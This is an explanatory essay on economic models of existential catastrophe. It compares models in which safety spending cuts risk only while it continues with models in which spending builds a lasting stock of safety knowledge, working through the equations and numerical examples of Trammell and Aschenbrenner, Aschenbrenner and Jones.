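# Safety knowledge as an accumulated stock or a yearly spending flow in models of catastrophic risk

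## Hazard rates and two ways safety spending can work

Economic models of catastrophic risk describe how a society's choices about consumption, technology and safety change its chance of destroying itself. These catastrophes are existential, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an artificial intelligence beyond human control. Economists use the models to study whether faster growth makes humanity safer, how much income should go to prevention, and when to spend it. The answers depend heavily on how long the effects of safety spending last. In some models, spending lowers the risk only while it continues, but in others it pays for knowledge that keeps lowering the risk for years.

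Both kinds of model start from the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add the hazard rate up over time and call the total cumulative risk. The chance of survival follows from it:

S(t) = e^(−X(t))

Here X(t) is the cumulative risk between now and time t, and S(t) is the probability that civilisation survives to time t. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same formula in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of what might follow if AI systems took over the world's important decisions.

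If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year for a century, cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of survival is then e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because a catastrophe can happen in year 80, for example, only if civilisation survived the first 79 years.

The 0.1% figure is more a convention than a measurement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner tuned their simulation to give a present-day hazard of about 0.1%, matching a number from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% risk from AI over the next decade or so, or roughly 0.1% a year, which he calls conservative. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending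 on the question. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes pose a hazard below one in 870,000 a year, which is a tiny fraction of 0.1%.

In the long run, the starting hazard rate matters less than whether it falls and how fast. Growiec and Prettner point out that under a constant hazard rate, extinction is eventually certain and the expected wait is one divided by the rate, or 1,000 years at 0.1% a year. Halving the rate doubles the expected wait, but extinction is still certain. The table compares three paths that all begin at 0.1% a year.

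| Path of the hazard rate | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls by 1% of itself each year | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls as 0.1 / (100 + t), with t in years | 6.7% | 21% | Certain |

The two falling paths are hard to tell apart over the first century, but cumulative risk stays finite only on the path that falls by a constant percentage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-term survival is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite. A society that wants a long future therefore needs safety efforts that continue to lower the hazard rate fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

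### What the planner gives up

Economists usually study the tradeoff between safety and consumption by imagining a planner who divides a whole society's resources. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. The planner gives up a share s of this for safety, and people consume the rest, A(1 − s). The sacrifice can be a payment, such as for a service that detects pandemics early, or a ban on a risky production process, in which case society gives up the goods the process would have made.

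The planner then chooses s at every moment so as to make the following sum as large as possible:

∫ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt

The term u(C) is the well-being that people get from consumption, S(t) is the chance that anyone is alive at time t to enjoy it, and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the planner gives less weight to later years. More safety spending lowers u today and raises S at every later date. At the best level of spending, giving up the last unit of consumption lowers well-being today by as much as it raises expected future well-being. That gain equals the drop in the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future, which is all the discounted well-being that a society can expect from now on if it survives the present moment. The value of the future depends on later hazard rates too, since the planner has less reason to save a civilisation this year if it will probably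 perish next decade.

In Jones's simplified model, people choose safety spending once, live through one period, and face a one-time risk at the end of it. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious guess. The second is the risk itself, 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption, which is roughly 180 because US agencies value a life at around $10 million and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year. The product is 1.8%.

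When Jones solves the full model with his baseline assumptions, the best share of income to spend is much higher, 15.8%, and at half the risk it is still 8.3%. These results count only people now alive. They also assume, with very little data to support it, that half of the risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. Nobody knows how much a dollar of spending reduces extinction risk, so the 15.8% is best read as an illustration of how the tradeoff works.

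Actual spending is far below any of these figures. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put world consumption at about $72.5 trillion. They think Ord's number is probably far too low for their purposes, because it leaves out consumption that people forgo under regulation, and because many efforts against smaller disasters also reduce the risk of the largest ones.

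The parameter gamma governs how the tradeoff changes as a society grows richer. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, with an extra unit worth C^(−γ) at consumption level C. If gamma is 1, a person whose consumption doubles values the next dollar half as much. At 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the next dollar is worth about 35% as much, and at 2, which Jones uses, it is worth a quarter as much. When gamma is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so a person near the ceiling gains almost nothing from another dollar of consumption but still has their whole future to lose.

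Under such assumptions, a society spends a growing share of its resources on staying alive as it gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety", and its evidence includes the rising share of health care in overall spending. That rise fits the theory, but health care spending may be a poor guide to spending on preventing extinction, because health care mostly protects the person who receives it, while protection against extinction benefits everyone whether they pay or not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build on the same wealth effect to derive an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls as a richer society pays for safety.

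### The guard and the lock

This leaves open how long the protection lasts. For example, a warehouse owner who fears burglars can hire a guard, but must pay him every night. If the owner skips Tuesday's wages, the warehouse is unguarded on Tuesday night, however much he paid on Monday. If he hires the guard again on Wednesday, he is exactly as safe as if he had never missed a payment.

The warehouse owner can instead pay an engineer to design a better lock. The design then protects the warehouse every night without further fees, but it gradually becomes less effective as burglars learn to pick the lock, so the owner has to pay for improvements. If he waits ten years to hire the engineer, he won't immediately have the lock he would have had by starting earlier.

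A flow model is a model of the guard. The hazard rate h depends on technology and on safety spending at that moment only:

h(t) = h(A(t), s(t))

A stock model is a model of the lock. Spending pays for research, the research adds to a safety knowledge stock K, and the hazard rate depends on technology and on that stock:

h(t) = h(A(t), K(t))

K is the stock of results from past safety research that are still useful. It grows with new research and shrinks at the depreciation rate d, the share of the stock that stops being useful each year. Economists model machines the same way; in Growiec and Prettner's model, physical capital grows with investment and wears out at a constant rate. If d is 10%, half of today's safety knowledge is useless in under seven years. If d is 2%, it takes about 34 years. If d is 100%, each year's research protects only that year and the stock model becomes a flow model,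 so the two models differ partly in how fast they assume safety knowledge depreciates.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model is a flow model. It includes lasting safety knowledge, such as the ability to develop vaccines, as part of the technology level A. But A grows at a fixed rate, and the planner cannot buy more of the protective part. An earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, let the planner direct researchers toward either "consumption technology" or "safety technology", which makes safety knowledge much closer to a stock.

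Jones's model is also a flow model, but its single period lasts ten years in the baseline, so it does not distinguish money spent in the first year from money spent in the ninth. The economist Danial Lashkari noted that the model is static. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) wrote down an alternative in which today's safety spending changes the conditions at the start of the next period (the slides carry that date although they respond to the 2025 paper). He wrote the alternative as one equation and did not solve it.

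Catastrophic risk can also be divided into state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, and transition risk, which comes from the act of developing a new one. In slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons as an example of state risk. Their examples of transition risk are work in a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

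A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* offered a useful thought experiment in which growth stops for 1,000 years. If all risk is state risk, the hazard rate stays the same, and a rate of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the period. If all risk is transition risk, the hazard rate drops to almost nothing, because nobody is inventing anything dangerous. This distinction is separate from the one between flow and stock. Yearly spending on guards and a lasting stock of locks can each protect an arsenal, which is a state risk, or an experiment, which is a transition risk.

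### Whether lost time can be bought back

Suppose a society skips ten years of safety spending that would have cut its hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. In a flow model, this raises cumulative risk by 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 and lowers the chance of long-term survival by about half a percent. If the society survives those years, it can resume spending in year eleven and the hazard rate will drop at once to 0.05%, the same as if it had never stopped. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the best policy in their model "history-independent", meaning that what a planner should do now does not depend on what earlier planners did.

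In a stock model, the same society runs the extra risk during the ten years and also enters year eleven with less knowledge than it would have had without the delay. Ordinary spending then buys one year's worth of research, and the hazard stays above 0.05% until the stock catches up. Extra money might close the gap sooner. If ten teams can learn as much in one year as one team can in ten, the society can make up for its delay by funding all ten teams at once. No amount of money can do this if the later experiments need the results of the earlier ones.

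There are four main views of what safety spending can do and when. The first is that risk depends on current safety spending, so a society can buy protection in the year it needs it. The second is that risk depends on safety knowledge accumulated through past research. The third is that some safety work takes calendar time that money cannot shorten, because some steps cannot start until others finish. The fourth is that AI systems will do most of the work later, much faster than people can today.

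## The view that risk follows current safety spending

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model is the most developed version of the view that a society can buy protection in the year it needs it. They built it to fill a gap in an older argument by Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, who each suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that it will either not survive or leave behind for good. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that hardly anyone had given a strong reason to expect the danger to pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that a society eventually becomes rich enough to want to pay for its own safety.

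### How spending enters the hazard rate

Technology A, which sets potential consumption, grows at a constant rate g. Actual consumption is

C = A × x

where x is the share that people keep, or one minus the share they give up for safety. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β

The constant c scales the hazard rate. A one percent advance in technology raises the hazard rate by alpha percent if x stays the same, and a one percent fall in x lowers it by beta percent. In the simulation, alpha is 1 and beta is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts the rate to a quarter.

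Trammell and Aschenbrenner make alpha positive to grant the pessimist's premise that technology has made the world more dangerous and would keep doing so if policy never changed. They make beta greater than 1 so that safety spending has diminishing returns. With a beta of 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19% of the unprotected hazard. Going from two tenths down to one tenth removes only another 3%.

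They also assume that beta is greater than alpha, and the hopeful result depends on this. Replacing x with C/A in the hazard function gives

h = c × C^β / A^(β−α)

If a society freezes its consumption and puts all of its new productive capacity into safety, the hazard rate falls as technology advances, provided that beta exceeds alpha. With the simulation's values, it halves each time A doubles. If beta is less than or equal to alpha, a freeze is not enough, and only shrinking consumption toward zero could prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilisation.

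The evidence on beta is thin. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated in 2024 that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner value world consumption over the same decade at about $626 trillion in today's money. On these numbers, giving up 0.064% of consumption would remove more than 5% of the risk, which implies a beta of at least 87.

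They use this figure only to argue that safety spending has diminishing returns somewhere, not to claim that beta is 87 at every level of spending. If it were, a planner facing today's hazard rate of 0.1% would immediately give up roughly 3% of consumption and remove about 95% of the hazard. The simulation's beta of 2 makes safety far more expensive than that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked it partly to make the rise and fall of the hazard rate easy to see on a graph.

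### The date when spending begins

The planner chooses x by comparing a gain in consumption with a loss in safety. Raising x slightly adds A units of consumption for each unit of x, and each of those is worth C^(−γ) in well-being. It also raises the hazard rate by β × c × A^α × x^(β−1). The cost of that increase is the extra hazard multiplied by v, the value of the future. If the planner is spending anything on safety, the gain and the loss must be equal:

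A^(1−γ) × x^(−γ) = β × c × A^α × x^(β−1) × v

Multiplying both sides by x turns this first-order condition into something easier to read:

C^(1−γ) = β × h × v

The left side is the value of a small proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra danger that comes with it.

If the left side is larger even when x is 1, the planner spends nothing, because any sacrifice would cost more well-being now than it would save later. Setting x to 1 gives the technology level at which this stops being true:

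A^(−(α+γ−1)) = β × c × v

As technology advances, the left side shrinks and v grows, so the two sides meet exactly once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner label that date t*. Before t*, the best policy is to consume everything. After it, the planner always gives up something, and the share consumed is

x = (β × c × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

Year 0 of the simulation stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 stands for the present. In year 75 the left side of the readable condition is about 0.33 and the right side about 0.15, so the planner still spends nothing on safety. By about year 100 both sides are near 0.26 and spending begins.

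Over those 25 years, the hazard rate grows by 65%, the value of a given proportional rise in consumption falls by 22%, and the value of the future rises by only a few percent. In this simulation, the planner starts spending on safety mostly because the world has become more dangerous. Getting richer matters more later, when it lets the planner keep sacrificing more for safety.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

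Before t*, nothing offsets the risk from technology, and the hazard rate rises at α × g, or 2% a year in the simulation. After t*, the planner cuts x fast enough that the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed in the 1950s that inequality first grows and then shrinks as a country develops. Nancy Stokey derived a similar curve for pollution in 1998, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function closely resembles hers for environmental damage.

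The long-run speed of the fall follows from the formula for x. Once v has nearly stopped growing, x falls each year by

(α + γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g = 1.5 / 2.5 × 2% = 1.2%

Technology pushes the hazard rate up by 2% a year. Because beta is 2, the 1.2% fall in x pushes it down by 2.4%, and the net effect is a fall of 0.4% a year. The general expression is

(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g

which gives 0.5 / 2.5 × 2%, or 0.4% again. At this speed the hazard rate takes about 173 years to halve.

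The planner never has to make people poorer to achieve this. Potential consumption grows by 2% a year and x falls by 1.2% a year, so actual consumption grows by 0.8% a year. Extra output goes partly to consumption and partly to safety, and the share going to safety keeps rising.

### Why survival depends on gamma

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, in this model, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. The condition C^(1−γ) = β × h × v shows why.

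When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks toward zero as consumption grows. The value of the future, v, cannot grow without limit because well-being has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%, for example, v cannot exceed 100. Since v is nearly constant in the long run, the hazard rate must shrink with the left side. It falls by a constant percentage each year, so cumulative risk stays finite.

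When gamma is 1, the left side is always 1. The value of the future grows linearly, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the chance of long-run survival above zero. With the simulation's other values, the hazard rate approaches 1/t, which is 0.1% a year in year 1,000, and the chance of having survived roughly halves each time the elapsed time doubles.

When gamma is below 1, well-being has no ceiling, and the gain from more consumption grows as fast as the value of the future. The planner then accepts a constant hazard rate. At a gamma of 0.5, this rate would be 0.5% a year, and the expected time until catastrophe would be 200 years. The planner still cares about the future, but more consumption is worth so much that running the risk remains the best policy.

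Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several macroeconomic studies that support a gamma above 1. But at a gamma of 1.1, the hazard rate would eventually fall by less than 0.1% a year, compared with 0.67% at a gamma of 2. Economists also estimate gamma from ordinary saving and working decisions, so applying it to a society many times richer than any that has existed is a large extrapolation.

The threshold does not depend on the discount rate. A planner who cares little about distant generations still drives the hazard rate toward zero, because a rich society has a lot to lose even within the next few decades. But a more patient planner exposes people to less danger while the rate falls. Halving the discount rate from 2% to 1% doubles the ceiling on the value of the future and, in the long run, lowers the hazard rate at any given date by about 43%.

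### What the simulation shows

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a discount rate (rho) of 2%, a gamma of 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, all from the middle of the range in macroeconomics. They set the starting level of technology so that a year of life in year 75 is worth four times a person's annual consumption, which roughly matches a published estimate. With alpha at 1 and beta at 2, they find a 65% chance of long-term survival from today.

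The table gives approximate values along the planner's best path, calculated from the formula for x. Its last column is the hazard rate the society would face if it stopped spending in that year.

| Year of the simulation | Share consumed (x) | Consumption (today = 1) | Hazard rate per year | Hazard rate if spending stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (today) | 100% | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
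| 200 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% | 1.3% |
| 300 | 8% | 7.6 | 0.07% | 9.7% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 17 | 0.045% | 72% |

A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43. Only about 8% of that falls in the 25 years before spending begins. A third falls in the following century, when the hazard rate is already declining, and roughly a quarter falls after year 400. The slow decline in the hazard rate therefore adds more to the total risk than the delay in spending does.

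Trammell and Aschenbrenner tuned the peak to fall around year 100, just as they tuned today's hazard rate, so its timing is an input to the model and the 65% is not a forecast. If safety were cheaper than a beta of 2 implies, the planner would begin earlier and the hazard rate would fall faster. As beta becomes very large, the hazard rate's long-run decline approaches 1% a year.

### Why past neglect does not matter

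The formula for x contains today's technology and the value of the future, and the value of the future depends only on what happens from today onward. Past spending appears in neither, so the best policy does not depend on history.

If a society should begin safety spending in year 100 but waits until year 125, its hazard rate climbs from 0.18% to 0.29% a year during the delay. In year 125 it starts giving up 27% of its potential consumption, and its hazard rate drops at once to 0.16%. Both figures are the same as they would be if it had been spending for 25 years. The delay adds about 0.016 to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of long-term survival, as seen from today, from about 65% to about 64%. It leaves no backlog of research or shortage of trained people, and it doesn't raise the later cost of safety.

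The same assumption makes protection very fragile. By year 300, the society has spent on safety for two centuries and gives up 92% of what it could consume. If it stopped spending for one year, its hazard rate would jump to 9.7%, adding more cumulative risk than the whole previous century. By year 400, a year without spending would carry about a 50% chance of catastrophe. A society with a lasting stock of safety knowledge would keep most of its protection through a one-year lapse. Compared with the stock assumption, the flow assumption therefore makes catching up on safety look easier and interruptions in spending look more dangerous.

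Trammell and Aschenbrenner also rely on history-independence when they study faster growth. It lets them treat a sudden jump in technology as a jump forward in time, with the right safety policy available immediately.

### Smoother spending and redundant safeguards

A planner who spends nothing on safety until year 100 is hard to reconcile with the last century, when safety spending rose from almost nothing and the hazard rate arguably rose too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this mismatch and attribute it to the shape of the hazard function. In the main model, the first dollar of safety spending has only a modest effect, so it isn't worth spending while consumption is scarce.

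In an appendix they change the function so that the first dollar is extremely effective:

h = c × A^α × x^β × [1 − (1 − x)^ε] / x

Here epsilon is a number between one half and 1, set to 0.6. Giving up 1% of consumption cuts the hazard rate by about 7%, compared with 2% in the main model. The planner spends on safety from the beginning, and x declines smoothly while the hazard rate rises, levels off and falls. In the long run the hazard rate falls at 0.4% a year, as in the main model, because the change matters mainly when spending is small.

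Their other variant starts from a story about how safeguards work. Each unit of consumption carries some risk of causing a catastrophe, and society can attach safeguards to it. If each safeguard fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, two safeguards fail together one time in a hundred. A society that consumes half of its potential has one safeguard for each unit of consumption, and a society that consumes a third has two. The hazard function is

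h = c × A × x × e^(−b(1−x)/x)

where a larger b means more reliable safeguards. With safeguards that fail one time in ten, consuming half of potential output cuts the hazard rate to a twentieth of its unprotected level, and consuming a third cuts it to one part in 300. The corresponding figures in the main model are a quarter and a ninth.

Safety is much cheaper in this variant, so the planner can keep consumption higher while reducing risk faster. The share consumed falls in proportion to 1/t instead of by a constant percentage each year. The hazard rate eventually falls by g × (γ − 1), or 1% a year, so it halves about every 69 years. These results depend heavily on safeguards failing independently. If one war or one corrupt regulator could disable them all, a tenth safeguard would add very little protection.

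Both variants are still flow models. In the first, the hazard rate depends on this year's x, as in the main model. In the second, society makes new safeguards in every period and attaches them to that period's consumption, with none left over for the next year. This variant can look like a stock model because people usually think of safeguards as durable equipment.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also extend the model to transition risk by letting the hazard rate depend on how fast technology is advancing. When technology grows at a constant percentage rate, its speed of advance is proportional to its level, so the planner's problem keeps the same form and the Kuznets curve still appears if beta is large enough. Broader proofs cover many other hazard functions. In all of these versions, the only safety spending that affects the current hazard rate is current spending.

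In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that technological development can lower risk indirectly in two ways, by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making a planner more willing to pay for safety. The solutions resemble the vaccines that the 2024 model counts as part of A, and willingness to pay is the 2024 model's mechanism. The abstract leaves open whether a planner can also pay to accumulate safety knowledge. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Web Smith quotes three passages from the new version, but they concern stagnation, the pace of experiments and discounting. The 2024 equations therefore remain the clearest statement of the flow view.

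### The case for treating safety as a flow

Much real-world safety work has to be repeated every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention testing wastewater to catch pandemics early. A sample taken this week can reveal a virus that is spreading now, but not one that escapes from a laboratory next year. Similarly, a nuclear inspector who found no diversion of uranium in March has to return, because the site's operators could begin diverting it in April.

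Restraint fits the flow model even better. When a government bans a dangerous production process, society gives up goods every year the ban is in force. If the government lifts the ban, companies can start the process and the danger returns, however long the ban lasted, because a ban does nothing to make the process safe.

Dangerous knowledge tends to last. People who know how to build nuclear weapons or engineer a pathogen are unlikely to forget, so a society that relies on restraint has to exercise it for as long as the knowledge exists. As the society grows richer, restraint requires it to give up more potential output.

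The size of the sacrifice in the simulation also suggests that it represents restraint rather than research. By year 300 the planner gives up more than nine tenths of potential consumption. It is hard to imagine a research programme that could usefully use most of the world's output, but a society could easily forgo that much by refusing to use technologies it considers too dangerous.

This view is less convincing about how quickly spending produces protection. A government can ban a process in a day if it already knows which process is dangerous and can detect violations. Wastewater testing, however, needs laboratories, trained staff and methods for recognising an unfamiliar virus. Once these exist, the yearly spending to run them is a flow, and the protection ends if that spending stops. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that a society can get full protection on the day it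 decides to pay, which is impossible if it has never developed these capabilities.

In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an early draft because rich countries may still pay for war and dangerous technology if they fear being conquered. Becoming richer does not remove that fear, so the hazard rate might not fall even when everyone would prefer it to. The 2024 version still assumes that a single planner decides the spending, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions about growth. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal, even by the standards of a government that gives little weight to future generations.

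This objection would also apply to a stock model with a single planner, but it is a bigger problem for a flow model. Countries that rely on restraint have to agree to it again every year, while the sacrifice grows. By year 300 of the simulation, each country could consume about twelve times as much if it gave up its safety measures, and everyone would face the resulting danger.

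## The view that risk follows accumulated safety knowledge

Once a society learns how to make a dangerous technology safe, it does not have to repeat the same sacrifice every year. Economists had built this kind of learning into growth models before Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote their flow model. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, a planner pays for safety research whose results last forever. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published that model as a working paper in 2020 and replaced it with the flow model in 2024.

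### Safety research in two growth models

The planner in the 2019 draft divides people among four jobs. Scientists look for either consumption ideas or safety ideas, and workers use the existing ideas to make either consumption goods or safety goods. Aschenbrenner's examples of safety goods include pollution control, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and laboratory equipment that keeps an engineered pathogen from escaping.

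Safety technology, B, is the number of safety ideas that scientists have found so far. It grows each year by

B' = N^λ × B^φ

where N is the number of safety scientists and lambda is the parallelisation exponent. Phi measures how much existing ideas help scientists to find new ones, and it is always below 1. Nothing in the equation subtracts from B, so safety ideas never go out of date. If phi is 0, B is simply the running total of all past research.

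But the hazard rate doesn't depend on B directly. It depends on the safety goods, H, that workers make with those ideas this year:

H = W × B^η

h = c × C^a / H^b

Here W is the number of safety workers, and eta measures how much more each worker can do as ideas accumulate. In the simulation, a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so a 1% rise in total consumption raises the hazard rate by 0.4%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by 0.3%.

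This is a mixture of a stock and a flow. If half of the safety workers leave for a year, the hazard rate rises immediately by about 23%, then drops back as soon as they return. If all of the safety scientists leave for ten years, the hazard rate doesn't change on the day they leave, because the workers still have every idea found so far. But B stops growing, and when the scientists return they resume where they left off. With ordinary staffing afterwards, they stay ten years behind permanently. The lost research matters less as the total grows, but in the long run that growth is at most 1% a year in the simulation, so the proportional shortfall takes at least 69 years to halve.

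The planner uses a different rule for each group. For workers, the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

b × h × w / (1 − a × h × w)

where w is the value of the future, measured in years of current consumption. The top of the fraction is what safety goods gain by lowering today's hazard rate. The bottom is the value of consumption minus the danger that it adds. With a hazard rate of 0.1% and a future worth 160 years of consumption, there should be about one safety worker for every 20 consumption workers. This roughly matches the starting point of the simulation, in which about 95% of workers make consumption goods today.

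A scientist's ideas will still be in use centuries later, so a planner deciding how many scientists should work on safety has to consider more than today's hazard rate. The planner has to add up the risk that a new safety idea will remove at every later date and compare the total with the value of a new consumption idea.

In the simulation, the planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later, even though research takes longer to pay off. Durability alone gives safety research no advantage, because a scientist who leaves consumption research gives up ideas that would also have lasted forever. The ratio of safety scientists to consumption scientists also equals the same ratio for workers multiplied by a factor that is small while safety technology grows more slowly than consumption technology.

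Risk can rise even while the stock of safety knowledge keeps growing. If the planner keeps the share of people in each job fixed, consumption technology and safety technology grow equally fast in the long run, and the hazard rate rises whenever a is larger than b. With Aschenbrenner's values and population growth of 1% a year, it rises by 0.15% to 0.3% a year, depending on how productive research is.

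Survival requires the planner to keep moving people into safety work, and even that may not be enough. Let r be the percentage by which new ideas raise output per worker in the long run when the population grows by one percent. If nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant, each one percent of population growth raises the hazard rate by a − b percent, while the resulting safety ideas lower it by b × r percent. Aschenbrenner uses estimates for the whole economy, which put r between 0.5 and 2, and assumes that they also apply to safety research. If r is 0.5, survival is possible when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, because 0.1 is less than 0.15, but catastrophe is certain when a is 0.75 and b is 0.45, because 0.3 is more than 0.225.

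He had no good data on safety spending, so he could not measure a or b directly. He inferred that a is probably larger than b because both safety efforts and danger seem to have grown over the past century. That is weak support for the model, since its conclusion about whether humanity can survive at all depends on a and b.

The idea of two kinds of research comes from a model of ordinary deaths. In *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2016), scientists can invent either consumption ideas or life-saving ideas. A person's chance of dying in a given year falls with the life-saving goods they buy that year, such as medicines, airbags and lifeguard services. An airbag design lasts, but it protects only people whose cars have airbags, and a lifeguard has to be at the pool every day.

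This model also combines a stock and a flow, but consumption does not make life more dangerous in it, so mortality falls toward zero even if the share of people in each job never changes. As a society gets richer, the return to inventing life-saving ideas rises, and research shifts toward them (US National Bureau of Economic Research [NBER], 2013). If extra consumption loses value quickly enough, the best policy can limit consumption growth to, for example, 1% a year when 4% is feasible.

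### The plain stock model

Both of these models combine lasting ideas with workers who apply them. To see what accumulation does on its own, we can leave out the workers and let knowledge protect people directly:

K' = R(s) − d × K

h = h(A, K)

K' is the yearly change in the stock of safety knowledge, K, and R(s) is the research the planner funds by giving up a share s of potential consumption. R rises with s, but each extra dollar in a given year buys less research than the one before. The hazard rate falls as K rises.

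If d is 10%, meaning a tenth of results stop being useful each year, and research produces 10 new results a year, the stock K settles at 100, because the 10 new results replace the 10 that are lost. If the society then halves its research, K falls toward 50 over the following decades. Aschenbrenner's safety technology is like a stock with a d of zero, which never needs replacing. Estimates of d for ordinary business research are well above zero.

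In the 2024 flow model, the only thing affected by policy that the planner has to track is whether civilisation has survived. In a stock model, the planner also has to track K, the stock of safety knowledge. Two planners with the same technology and prospects should therefore act differently if one inherited more safety knowledge.

### What one more unit of knowledge is worth

Suppose a society gains one extra unit of safety knowledge at time t and changes nothing else. We can find what that unit is worth by following it to a later date τ.

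By date τ, only e^(−d(τ−t)) of the unit is still useful. Let m(τ) be the amount by which a full unit of knowledge lowers the hazard rate at τ. This reduction is worth m(τ)v(τ), where v(τ) is the value of the future from τ on, because a catastrophe would destroy that future. The society benefits only if it survives from t to τ, which has probability S(τ)/S(t). The planner also discounts the benefit by e^(−ρ(τ−t)) because it comes later.

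Multiplying these terms and adding up over all later dates gives the value of the extra unit:

Q(t) = ∫ e^(−(ρ+d)(τ−t)) × [S(τ)/S(t)] × m(τ) × v(τ) dτ

with the sum running from t to infinity. The planner might spend a little less on safety later because of the extra knowledge, but this doesn't change the value of a small unit. If later spending was already at its best level, a slight change in it costs as much as it gains.

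In the formula, depreciation works like a higher discount rate. A benefit 20 years away counts for less both because the planner is impatient and because much of the knowledge will be out of date by then.

If m, v and the hazard rate are constant, the sum simplifies to

Q = m × v / (ρ + d + h)

With a discount rate of 2% and a hazard rate of 0.1%, safety knowledge that depreciates at 10% a year is worth about 8 times the protection it gives in its first year. This multiple rises to about 24 if the knowledge depreciates at 2% a year, and to about 48 if it never depreciates.

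The planner should then spend on research until the next sacrifice costs as much as it gains:

A × C^(−γ) = R'(s) × Q(t)

The left side is the well-being that people lose when the planner raises s slightly. R'(s) is the extra research that this buys, and Q(t) is the value of each unit of it. The matching condition in a flow model is

A × C^(−γ) = f(t) × v(t)

where f(t) is the amount by which a slight rise in s lowers the hazard rate at that moment. The left sides are identical. The difference is that the flow condition contains only today's reduction in risk, while Q(t) contains the reduction at every later date. A flow planner still cares about the future, since v is the value of everything to come, but this year's spending can protect that future only from this year's risk.

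The value of knowledge also behaves like the price of a share. Its protection is like a dividend, and the equation for Q can be written as

(ρ + d + h) × Q = m × v + Q'

where Q' is the yearly rise in Q. The left side is the return that the planner requires, which has to cover impatience, depreciation and the chance that nobody survives to benefit. The right side is this year's protection plus any rise in the value of the knowledge. Aschenbrenner's equation for the value of a safety idea has the same form with a d of zero, and an added term for the help that each idea gives to later research.

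### The flow model as a limiting case

It might seem that making d very large in the stock model would turn it into a flow model. But K settles at R/d, so a very large d would simply leave the society with almost no knowledge and no protection. To isolate the effect of how long research lasts, we need to keep the eventual level of protection the same for every d. We can do this by letting each unit of research add d units to the stock:

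K' = d × (R(s) − K)

With steady research, K now settles at R whatever d is. If research changes, K moves toward the new level at a speed set by d. K is then an average of past research in which older work counts for less:

K(t) = ∫ d × e^(−d(t−τ)) × R(s(τ)) dτ

with the sum running over all dates up to t. The average age of the research in this sum is 1/d years. As d grows without bound, only the research of this moment counts, K becomes equal to R(s(t)), and the hazard rate becomes h(A, R(s)), as in a flow model.

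The planner's condition changes in the same way. A unit of research is now worth d × Q, and with constant m, v and h this is

d / (ρ + d + h) × m × v

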